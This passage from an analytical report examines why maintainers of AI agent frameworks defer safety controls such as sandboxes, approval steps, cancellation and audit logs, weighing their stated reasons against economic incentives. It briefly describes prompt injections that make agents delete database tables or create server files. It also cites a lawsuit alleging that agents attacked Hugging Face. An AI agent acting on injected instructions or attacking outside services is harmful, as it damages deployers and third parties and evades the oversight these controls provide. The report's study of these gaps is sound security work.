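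A LlamaIndex developer replied that features like this will always have exploits and that "It's the developers role to use this feature safely". Here "developers" means people who build applications with LlamaIndex, whom this report calls deployers. The commenter also cited the project's security policy. LlamaIndex's *Security Policy*, in a copy archived in March 2025, makes developers responsible for the security of their tools and warns that flaws in code with a documented security notice probably won't earn a bounty.

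The maintainers argue that the deployer should set the limits, because only the deployer knows what the database contains, who will be asking questions and which changes are legitimate. This is convincing for permissions. A deployer can connect the agent through a read-only database account, so that a command to delete a table fails however the attacker phrases it, and LlamaIndex's maintainers can't create that account for them.

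However, deployers can choose a limit only if someone has built it. LlamaIndex could block commands that change data unless the deployer allows them, and its maintainers would need to write that check only once. Shen and colleagues doubt that users know enough to configure such features safely, and suspect that many care more about convenience than safety. The maintainers could answer that the check would be one more incomplete filter. It would not stop a stranger from reading private records, but it would protect careless deployers from losing a table, as happens in the published example.

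GitHub Advisory Database's *SQL injection in llama-index* (2024) still listed no patched version a week after the flaw became public. LlamaIndex's maintainers did fix a similar SQL injection in a different query component rather than leave it to the deployer. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-12911*, a prompt injection could make that component create files on the server until version 0.5.1 of the affected package. The maintainers may have treated the two flaws differently because a deployer who connects a database expects SQL commands to change it, but doesn't expect a question to create files.

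Langflow took the same position more explicitly and has since moved away from part of it. In its documentation for version 1.8, Langflow told deployers that it did not isolate users from one another within a process and that isolation was their responsibility. Version 1.13, released on 22 October 2026 (Langflow, 2026), required users to sign in by default. Version 1.13.2 let only administrators write custom code by default, including on existing installations that upgrade. Deployers can reverse both changes, but those who keep the default settings are now better protected.

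The responsibility argument is weakest for controls that have to be part of the agent loop. A deployer can decide which emails need approval, but can't easily add pausing or cancellation to a loop built to run straight through. Similarly, deployers have to decide whose signing keys to trust, but it would be wasteful for each of them to write the code that checks a signature.

### The control removes functions people want

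MetaGPT organises agents into a simulated software company. One of them, the QaEngineer, tests new programs by running them, and a flaw published in January 2024 let it execute arbitrary code. A MetaGPT developer responded that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality".

Shen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a clean-up utility. If a user asks MetaGPT to write one, the QaEngineer has to delete files to test it. The argument is that restrictions make the product worse, because a testing agent must be able to run any program its users might request, and every restriction would block some of those programs.

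But restricting where a program runs doesn't always restrict what it can do. A filter that bans deletion would break the clean-up utility, while a container would let it delete any number of test files without touching the user's own. The argument is therefore much stronger against filters than against sandboxes. Containers suit some tasks badly, such as changing a live database, but those exceptions don't justify running everything else on the host.

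It can also be hard to agree on which functions to keep. On 24 November 2025, jordanrfrazier (2025), a Langflow collaborator, proposed restricting the code that runs when Langflow validates a user's component. An automated reviewer found that the restriction blocked "requests", a popular Python library for contacting websites, even though one of the proposal's tests required users to be able to import it. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that the validation feature had run users' code without a sandbox in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. If jordanrfrazier had the authority to accept changes, Langflow had been deferring this control since the proposal.

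Vulnerability databases disagree about whether MetaGPT's developers fixed the flaw. GitHub Advisory Database's *Code execution in metagpt* (2024) lists releases up to 0.6.6 as affected and no version as patched, while GCVE's *PYSEC-2024-9* (2024) lists the flaw as fixed in 0.6.5. GitHub's entry is probably right, because Shen and colleagues also count the flaw as unmitigated. The GCVE entry dates from the day the flaw was published, and whoever wrote it may have assumed that the release after the last known vulnerable one was safe. A deployer who relied on that entry could have upgraded to 0.6.5 and remained exposed.

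A later MetaGPT flaw is harder to excuse as a trade-off. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Foundation Agents MetaGPT actionoutput_str_to_mapping Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a function that uses a user-supplied string to execute Python code without properly checking it first. Judging by its name, the function only has to turn text into structured data, which doesn't require running the text as a program. Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw to the vendor on 19 September 2025, asked for updates twice, and published it 112 days after the initial report.

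Network restrictions and least privilege do limit what an agent can do, since it has fewer tools. Requiring approval also limits an agent that is supposed to work overnight. But a cancel function doesn't limit what the agent can do, and an audit log mainly uses storage and reduces privacy somewhat.

### The risk does not exist yet

SynthOrg's early plans postponed workspace isolation, which keeps agents from overwriting one another's files. Each agent would edit its own copy of the code, and the framework would merge the copies one at a time and pass any conflicts to a person or a reviewing agent. The first product would run only one agent, so SynthOrg's author expected no simultaneous edits to manage. A control that prevents only one kind of harm adds no protection while the product can't cause that harm.

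This is the most sound of the six arguments. When its premises are true, the missing control doesn't count as deferred. SynthOrg's author also designed the interfaces for later features in advance, which should make those features easier to add.

Even a single agent can overwrite someone's work if that person edits the same file while the agent is running, though ordinary version control arguably handles most such accidents. A more serious problem is that SynthOrg planned cooperation between agents for milestone 4 and isolation for "M4+", so agents may start working together before they are isolated. Deferring a control this way is safe only if maintainers hold back the new capability until the control is ready. MCP had no such safeguard, so its missing authorization became more serious once people ran servers remotely.

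For a project with a single local agent, the same reasoning can justify postponing signatures between agents or a command that halts a whole fleet, but not a sandbox for an agent that already runs shell commands or approval for one that already sends email. SynthOrg's author was consistent on this point, planning to include a sandbox for file tools in the first product.

### The control would burden everyone

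In their March 2026 plans, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers expected most features for large companies, such as audit trails and single sign-on, to become optional extensions. They accepted that these companies' needs were real, but wrote that "they shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else". Everyone who writes software for MCP has to deal with whatever is in the core specification, but only some users need these controls.

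Keeping a core small can also improve security. OpenClaw has moved functions from its core into plugins, so the core depends on fewer outside packages and a malicious package update has fewer ways to reach users.

An optional control in a protocol, like A2A's card signatures, works only when both sides use it. The maintainers' best reply is that a compulsory control has the same weakness if small projects ignore it or implement it badly. An extension at least lets the companies that need the control test it first. MCP's maintainers generally prefer to release an experimental version and revise it after people have used it in production. They also described the enterprise work as the least defined of their four priorities, and it had no working group yet, so they could hardly have made the results compulsory.

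Concern for other users is a weaker argument against a control that works inside a single program, because an opt-in setting barely affects them. Langflow 1.13, for example, includes an append-only audit log that deployers turn on with one setting. That concern can explain why the log is off by default, but it would not have justified leaving the log out. It is also a weak objection to simple protections such as a cap on the number of rounds or an error message when a sandbox is missing.

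### There is not enough time to review it

The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that proposals outside their priorities would wait longer because "maintainer bandwidth is finite". At the time, the core maintainers reviewed every proposal, which they acknowledged was a bottleneck. They planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own areas.

OpenClaw accumulated 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. Its maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, and the reports rated critical were the least reliable.

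| Severity | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) | 28 (2%) |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) | 28 (2%) |

Maintainers argue that reports have to come before new controls because the same few people review both, and a report may describe a hole attackers can already use. If each of the 746 invalid reports took half an hour to assess (an invented figure), assessing them all would have required 373 hours, or more than nine 40-hour weeks. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, wrote that the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". The maintainers wrote a policy stating what OpenClaw is and isn't supposed to protect against, so that they could close a bad report by pointing to it.

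The large number of invalid reports is partly a result of OpenClaw's design. Some of Steinberger's examples are reports that, in effect, called the agent vulnerable because it runs commands. OpenClaw is meant to run commands, so the maintainers could properly close these reports, but fewer people might have sent them if commands had run in a sandbox by default. Steinberger also says that the number of reports fell as the team hardened the system. If the hardening caused the fall, building controls can save review time, though the written policy may also have discouraged some reports.

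Safety controls can also create review work. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-on skills, automatically flags suspicious skills. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly flagged.

Other projects have had similar trouble with reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless submissions. A listing on the bounty platform huntr includes eight consecutive LlamaIndex reports from November and December 2025, five marked as duplicates and three as merely "informative".

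Scarce review time is a believable reason for delaying a large change, such as a new identity system for a protocol or the saved state that approval needs, but less believable for a small change to a default setting. It also doesn't explain why, when something had to wait, the maintainers chose to delay a security control. MCP's maintainers, for example, had time for some proposals and ranked transport and communication between agents above deeper security work.

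### Are the stated reasons the real causes?

The Langflow, LlamaIndex and MetaGPT developers were replying to people who had reported flaws. They may not have considered the missing protection before then, in which case the reasons they gave came after the omission and don't explain it. Each comment also came from one person, who may not have spoken for the whole project. The LlamaIndex comment is the best evidence of a project's position because it cites a written policy.

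These replies also come from a small and unusual sample, the 10 flaws that developers acknowledged but did not fix. Those flaws mostly involved tools that acted on a model's output without proper checks. This helps explain why the first three arguments are about running code and database commands, and it makes those arguments weak evidence of why a project lacks a kill switch.

Plans are better evidence of maintainers' reasons than replies to complaints, because maintainers write them while setting priorities. SynthOrg's author gave the reason for postponing workspace isolation in the same document that set the milestone. But maintainers also write plans for an audience. The MCP maintainers' March post invited readers to join working groups, so they had a reason to make the neglected topics sound welcome. OpenClaw's figures come from a post in which Steinberger defended the project's security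 record, and his own team decided which reports were invalid.

Maintainers' later actions can show whether a reason was sufficient. Langflow's developers later built a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which people can sometimes escape too, so they can't have believed that an escapable sandbox was worthless. Something else must have changed. Different people may have made the decision, or the technology may have become easier to use. Outside pressure had also grown. Vaghela, in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added a Langflow flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1523* (2026) described an old version of Langflow as vulnerable because its components did not run in a sandbox.

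The timing doesn't show how much this pressure mattered. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.11, which added human approval of tool calls, on 22 July, eight days after IBM published its bulletin about the Python Interpreter. That is too soon for the bulletin to have prompted the feature, but the developers probably knew about the flaw earlier.

Reasons are more credible when the speaker has little to gain by giving them, as when MCP's maintainers called their own review process a bottleneck and the LangChain developer admitted that a filter was not a real fix. An argument for leaving the work to deployers is convenient for maintainers, so it needs more support from the project's behaviour. Maintainers don't mention money or competition in any of the six arguments, but both may affect these decisions even when maintainers sincerely believe the reasons they give.

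## Incentives that favour deferral

Maintainers don't mention money when they explain why they defer controls, but economists have long argued that it explains much missing security. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* begins with fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails.

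### A rule for when to build

A developer who considers only their own interests builds a control when

*C* < *s* × *B*

where *C* is the cost of the control, *B* is the loss it prevents and *s* is the share of that loss the developer would otherwise bear. Suppose a control costs $60,000 and prevents losses of $400,000 a year, and the developer's share is 5%. The developer would save $20,000 in the first year, which is less than the cost, and so defers. Building the control would have left everyone together $340,000 better off in that year. The developer's share would have to exceed 15% for the control to pay for itself within the year.

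These numbers are invented, and the rule leaves out later years. A control built once keeps preventing losses, so this developer would break even after three years. A small share therefore explains a deferral only if the developer doesn't look that far ahead or has more valuable work to do first.

Engineers can usually build something worth more to the project than a safety control. Suppose they could build either a control or a feature worth $100,000 a year to the project, and each would take six months. Building the control first delays the feature by six months, which costs the project $50,000. Building the feature first delays the control, which costs the project $10,000 and everyone together $200,000. The engineers therefore build the feature first, and if another one like it comes along, they build that too. A control can stay near the top of a roadmap for years in this way without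 anyone rejecting it.

Anderson explains that early features can matter a great deal because whoever leads early may keep the market. Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to a rival is expensive. Under those conditions, he considers "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. He adds that compulsory security makes a platform less attractive to the developers who build on it, whom its owner most needs to win over.

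OpenClaw's history fits this fairly well. It began as a weekend project in November 2025 and had about 388,000 stars by late August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). When the maintainers tightened the limits on an agent's workspace, users complained. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0 simplified installation by leaving complicated settings until later, and that it added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. This doesn't prove that the maintainers were pursuing growth, since they also defend the default as right for a personal assistant.

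### How much protection is worth buying

Even a firm that bears every loss itself should leave some risks alone. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much such a firm should spend. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra protection, and let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. If the firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to maximise

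[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, so the firm stops spending when the next dollar would reduce it by only a dollar. For two broad families of curves, Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, *vL*, and is usually well below that. Under some of their assumptions, the firm should spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much.

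The 37% ceiling holds only for some curves. Others can justify spending up to 100% of the expected loss, and the model excludes catastrophes. *L* also covers only the firm's own losses, which matters when a maintainer cites the ceiling to excuse a missing control. Suppose attacks on a framework's deployers cost everyone $500,000 a year on average, and a $60,000 control would prevent $400,000 of that. The control is well under the $185,000 ceiling for someone who bears all the losses, but it costs far more than the $9,250 ceiling for a developer who bears 5% of them.

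*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar split between a company that provides a language model and several firms that use it. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms add their own safety work before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider. The provider still has some reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it has to share that extra value with them in the negotiation, so it may invest too little.

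Maintainers of a free framework resemble the provider in Tsoy's model, except that they charge no fee. If the model applies to them, they have even less reason to invest in safety. This is an inference, because Tsoy studied safety training for language models and assumed ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot.

Nobody has measured *s* for an agent framework. It is probably small for direct losses, which fall mainly on deployers and their customers. OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability, as open-source licences generally do. Maintainers do lose reputation, and those who run their own agents face the same risks as other users.

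### Controls that deployers cannot see

Deployers could push maintainers to build controls by choosing safer frameworks, but only if they can tell which ones are safer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should sell. But buyers can't judge quality and will pay only for the average. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars with a quality of *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so no car sells at any price.

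Most frameworks are free, so their price can't fall. Instead, a careful maintainer fails to gain the extra users that a better control should attract. A deployer comparing products by name and settings could easily have rated CrewAI's SandboxPython, or OpenClaw's early "sandbox" setting, as highly as a working sandbox.

Hidden quality is a better explanation for weak sandboxes than for missing controls, such as stop buttons. Anyone can read the code and documentation of an open-source framework, so a developer who needs an approval step will soon find out if there isn't one. NanoClaw also attracted users by advertising its isolation.

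Akerlof noted that private institutions may arise to deal with hidden quality, and independent audits can do this for software. Anderson warned that audits can fail if the vendor pays, because the vendor will look for the most lenient evaluator. OpenClaw's 2026 audit came through a programme backed by OpenAI, which is one of OpenClaw's major donors and employs its creator, Peter Steinberger. The auditors don't seem to have been lenient, since they confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

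### Free riders and volunteers

Once somebody adds a good sandbox to an open-source framework, every deployer can use it, so each would rather let another do the work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses this incentive in three kinds of system, where reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the best single effort or the weakest one.

Suppose 100 firms share a framework, and each would lose $10,000 if it failed. A unit of work costs $1,000, and the chance of failure is *e*^(−*x*) after *x* units. A firm acting alone keeps working until the chance of failure is 10%, because further work would cost the firm more than it saves. The other 99 firms then have no reason to add anything. If the firms counted their losses together, they would continue until the chance was 0.1%. Varian shows more generally that adding identical firms raises the amount of work worth doing but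 not the amount they do.

In Varian's model, if the firms differ, the one with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work and the others do none. Maintainers publish before deployers respond, and Varian shows that acting in turn rather than at the same time never improves reliability and sometimes lowers it, because whoever goes first can do nothing and leave the work to the other.

Signed messages between companies are closer to the weakest-link case, since a signature is useless unless the other side checks it. The main difficulty there is coordination rather than free riding. Two identical companies would both be content with either a high standard or a low one, because neither gains by doing more than the other. This may partly explain why optional agent-card signatures spread slowly, though no one has tested this.

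In many projects, volunteers do the work. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. He says each report takes two to eight unbudgeted hours, or 4 to 24 hours a week in total. Some projects now receive hundreds of reports at once. At the same rate, 100 reports would take 200 to 800 hours, leaving a volunteer little time to build anything.

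Steinberger complained that the security industry "rewards disclosure, not repair". He wrote that because OpenClaw attracts so much attention, every catalogued vulnerability is "a career trophy" for whoever reports it. The example of the security company AISLE partly supports this. In early 2026 it advertised itself as the largest single source of OpenClaw advisories, with 15 of the 73 published by then. But it also claimed credit for helping to fix those 15 flaws.

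Steinberger wants researchers who find and fix a flaw to get more credit than those who only file an alarming report. But giving credit for repairs can also create bad incentives. According to GitHub, OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a contributor's changes had been merged, and some people copied others' pull requests to raise their count. The maintainers now look for evidence of thought and testing, which is harder to fake but takes longer to read.

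The curl project reopened security submissions after a month's break but no longer paid for them. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate.

Tencent later supplied OpenClaw with full-time maintainers for security and stability, NVIDIA contributed engineering time, and OpenAI provided computing and a tool that looks for flaws. In July 2026, OpenClaw announced its first full-time team, which included six engineers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the audit was part of a programme of the same name, in which security engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers and help write the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme produced 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects in its first week.

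Varian's model would predict help from companies like these, which run OpenClaw or build products on it and so have a lot to gain from its security. Few projects are popular enough to attract such support, and Steinberger says companies commonly keep a private copy of open-source software instead of contributing their improvements. OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default despite the help, so a shortage of labour can't be the whole reason.

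### Selling the control separately

A company that maintains a free framework may also sell a paid version, and safety controls are an obvious thing to charge for. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railway companies left the roofs off third-class carriages, though a roof would have cost little, to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. Anderson observes that software companies often do much the same by disabling features in the cheap version.

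Companies sell controls for agents, such as MuleSoft's kill switch and the cancel function in LangChain's hosted platform. Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw's technology and presents it as having security and controls fit for large companies. Red Hat offers a platform that filters an agent's tools by identity and keeps different customers' agents apart.

None of this shows that a company left a control out of a free framework in order to sell it. LangGraph's free library later gained functions for stopping a run, and both Microsoft and Red Hat contribute to OpenClaw's public code. Red Hat acknowledges a "lingering concern" that a single corporate backer could move a popular project's features into a paid version, and gives this as a reason for supporting an independent foundation. A company that expects to sell a control also has a reason to build it, and can build controls that volunteers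 would never have had time for.

### What pushes the other way

A security advisory increases the developer's share of the loss by attaching the project's name to the flaw. Even the prospect of an advisory can prompt a fix. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), OpenClaw patched a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a user's agent. The patch came in late January 2026, days before the public disclosure on 3 February. CrewAI removed its code interpreter within 92 days of hearing from CERT/CC. But a project seldom gets an advisory for never having built a control.

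Large customers can ask directly for a missing control. Red Hat calls runtime security "non-negotiable for enterprise adoption", and Atlassian and other companies pressed OpenClaw on audit records, identity and password handling. Demand from large companies also seems to have helped move agent identity up the Model Context Protocol's priority list in August 2026. But these customers ask for what they need themselves. A company whose security team can turn on a sandbox has little reason to insist that it be on for everyone else.

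Courts and legislators can change the developer's share of the losses directly. In the example above, making the developer pay for the other 95% would raise *s* to 100%, and the $60,000 control would be worth building. Varian shows that, when reliability depends on total effort, such a charge works if it falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. The maintainer can do so by adding a pause to the agent loop, and the deployer by setting up a read-only database account.

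Making one party liable for all losses works badly when both need to be careful. If the tax company had to compensate the bookkeeper's firm for every forged message, the firm would have no reason to check signatures. Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than a standard set by the court.

Liability also works better on companies than on volunteers, who may stop publishing. Tsoy finds a similar limit for regulation. A minimum safety level increases investment in the model, but a strict minimum reduces profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

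On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. European law, however, has become less urgent. The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the duties fall mainly on companies that sell or use such systems, they would have affected most frameworks only through requests from these customers, who now have more time before they need to make them.

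### Incentives or technical difficulty?

A control may also be late because it is hard to build. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a paper from the same year in which Anderson and Moore argued that difficulty was not the main problem in software generally. They said developers had better tools and training than ten years earlier and could write safer programs, but the industry gave them little reason to.

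*Security Incentivization* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt could earn bonuses, such as grade points, for improving the security of their code. The experiment compared this with an equivalent reward for general code quality and found that rewarding security can make code more secure. Students working for grades are in a very different position from maintainers of a popular framework, but the result shows that some people who write insecure code could have made it more secure.

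If maintainers defer safety controls because of incentives, they would first build the controls they themselves need, even difficult ones, and put off easy ones that mainly protect other people. They would add a deferred control when somebody complains, pays or threatens to sue. If they defer controls because of difficulty, they would build the easy ones first, whoever benefits, and add a deferred control when a missing technical piece becomes available.

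| What happened | If incentives decide | If difficulty decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing came before approval | Expected, since developers use traces | Expected, since traces don't pause the loop |
| LangGraph saved its state early | Expected, since developers want runs they can resume | Surprising, unless it is easy in a new design |
| OpenClaw's sandbox stayed off by default | Expected, since tighter limits annoy users | Surprising, since the sandbox already exists |
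| CrewAI removed its interpreter after CERT/CC's notice | Expected | Surprising, since it could have done so earlier |
| MCP's agent identity work was unfinished months after becoming a priority | Surprising, unless demand is still weak | Expected, since many parties must agree |

Incentives explain defaults and removals better than difficulty does, because there is little to build. Difficulty is the better explanation for identity, and the audit of OpenClaw suggests that it matters for permissions too. The auditors found that permissions sometimes failed to carry over from one step of an agent's request to the next. In other cases, the software checked one resource and then acted on another. OpenClaw's developers had already written permission checks and evidently wanted them to work, so a lack of incentive doesn't seem to explain these failures.

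Incentives and difficulty can both delay the same control, with incentives affecting when work starts and difficulty affecting how long it takes. Project dates can roughly separate the two. For OpenAI's approval feature, 271 of the 314 days (about 86%) between the March 2025 request and the release passed before anyone published code. For A2A's signature check in Python, 127 of the 134 days between the announcement of version 0.3 and the merging of the code passed before anyone proposed the change. Both cases suggest that priorities mattered more than programming, though developers may have been working in private, and A2A's signing rules were still unsettled.
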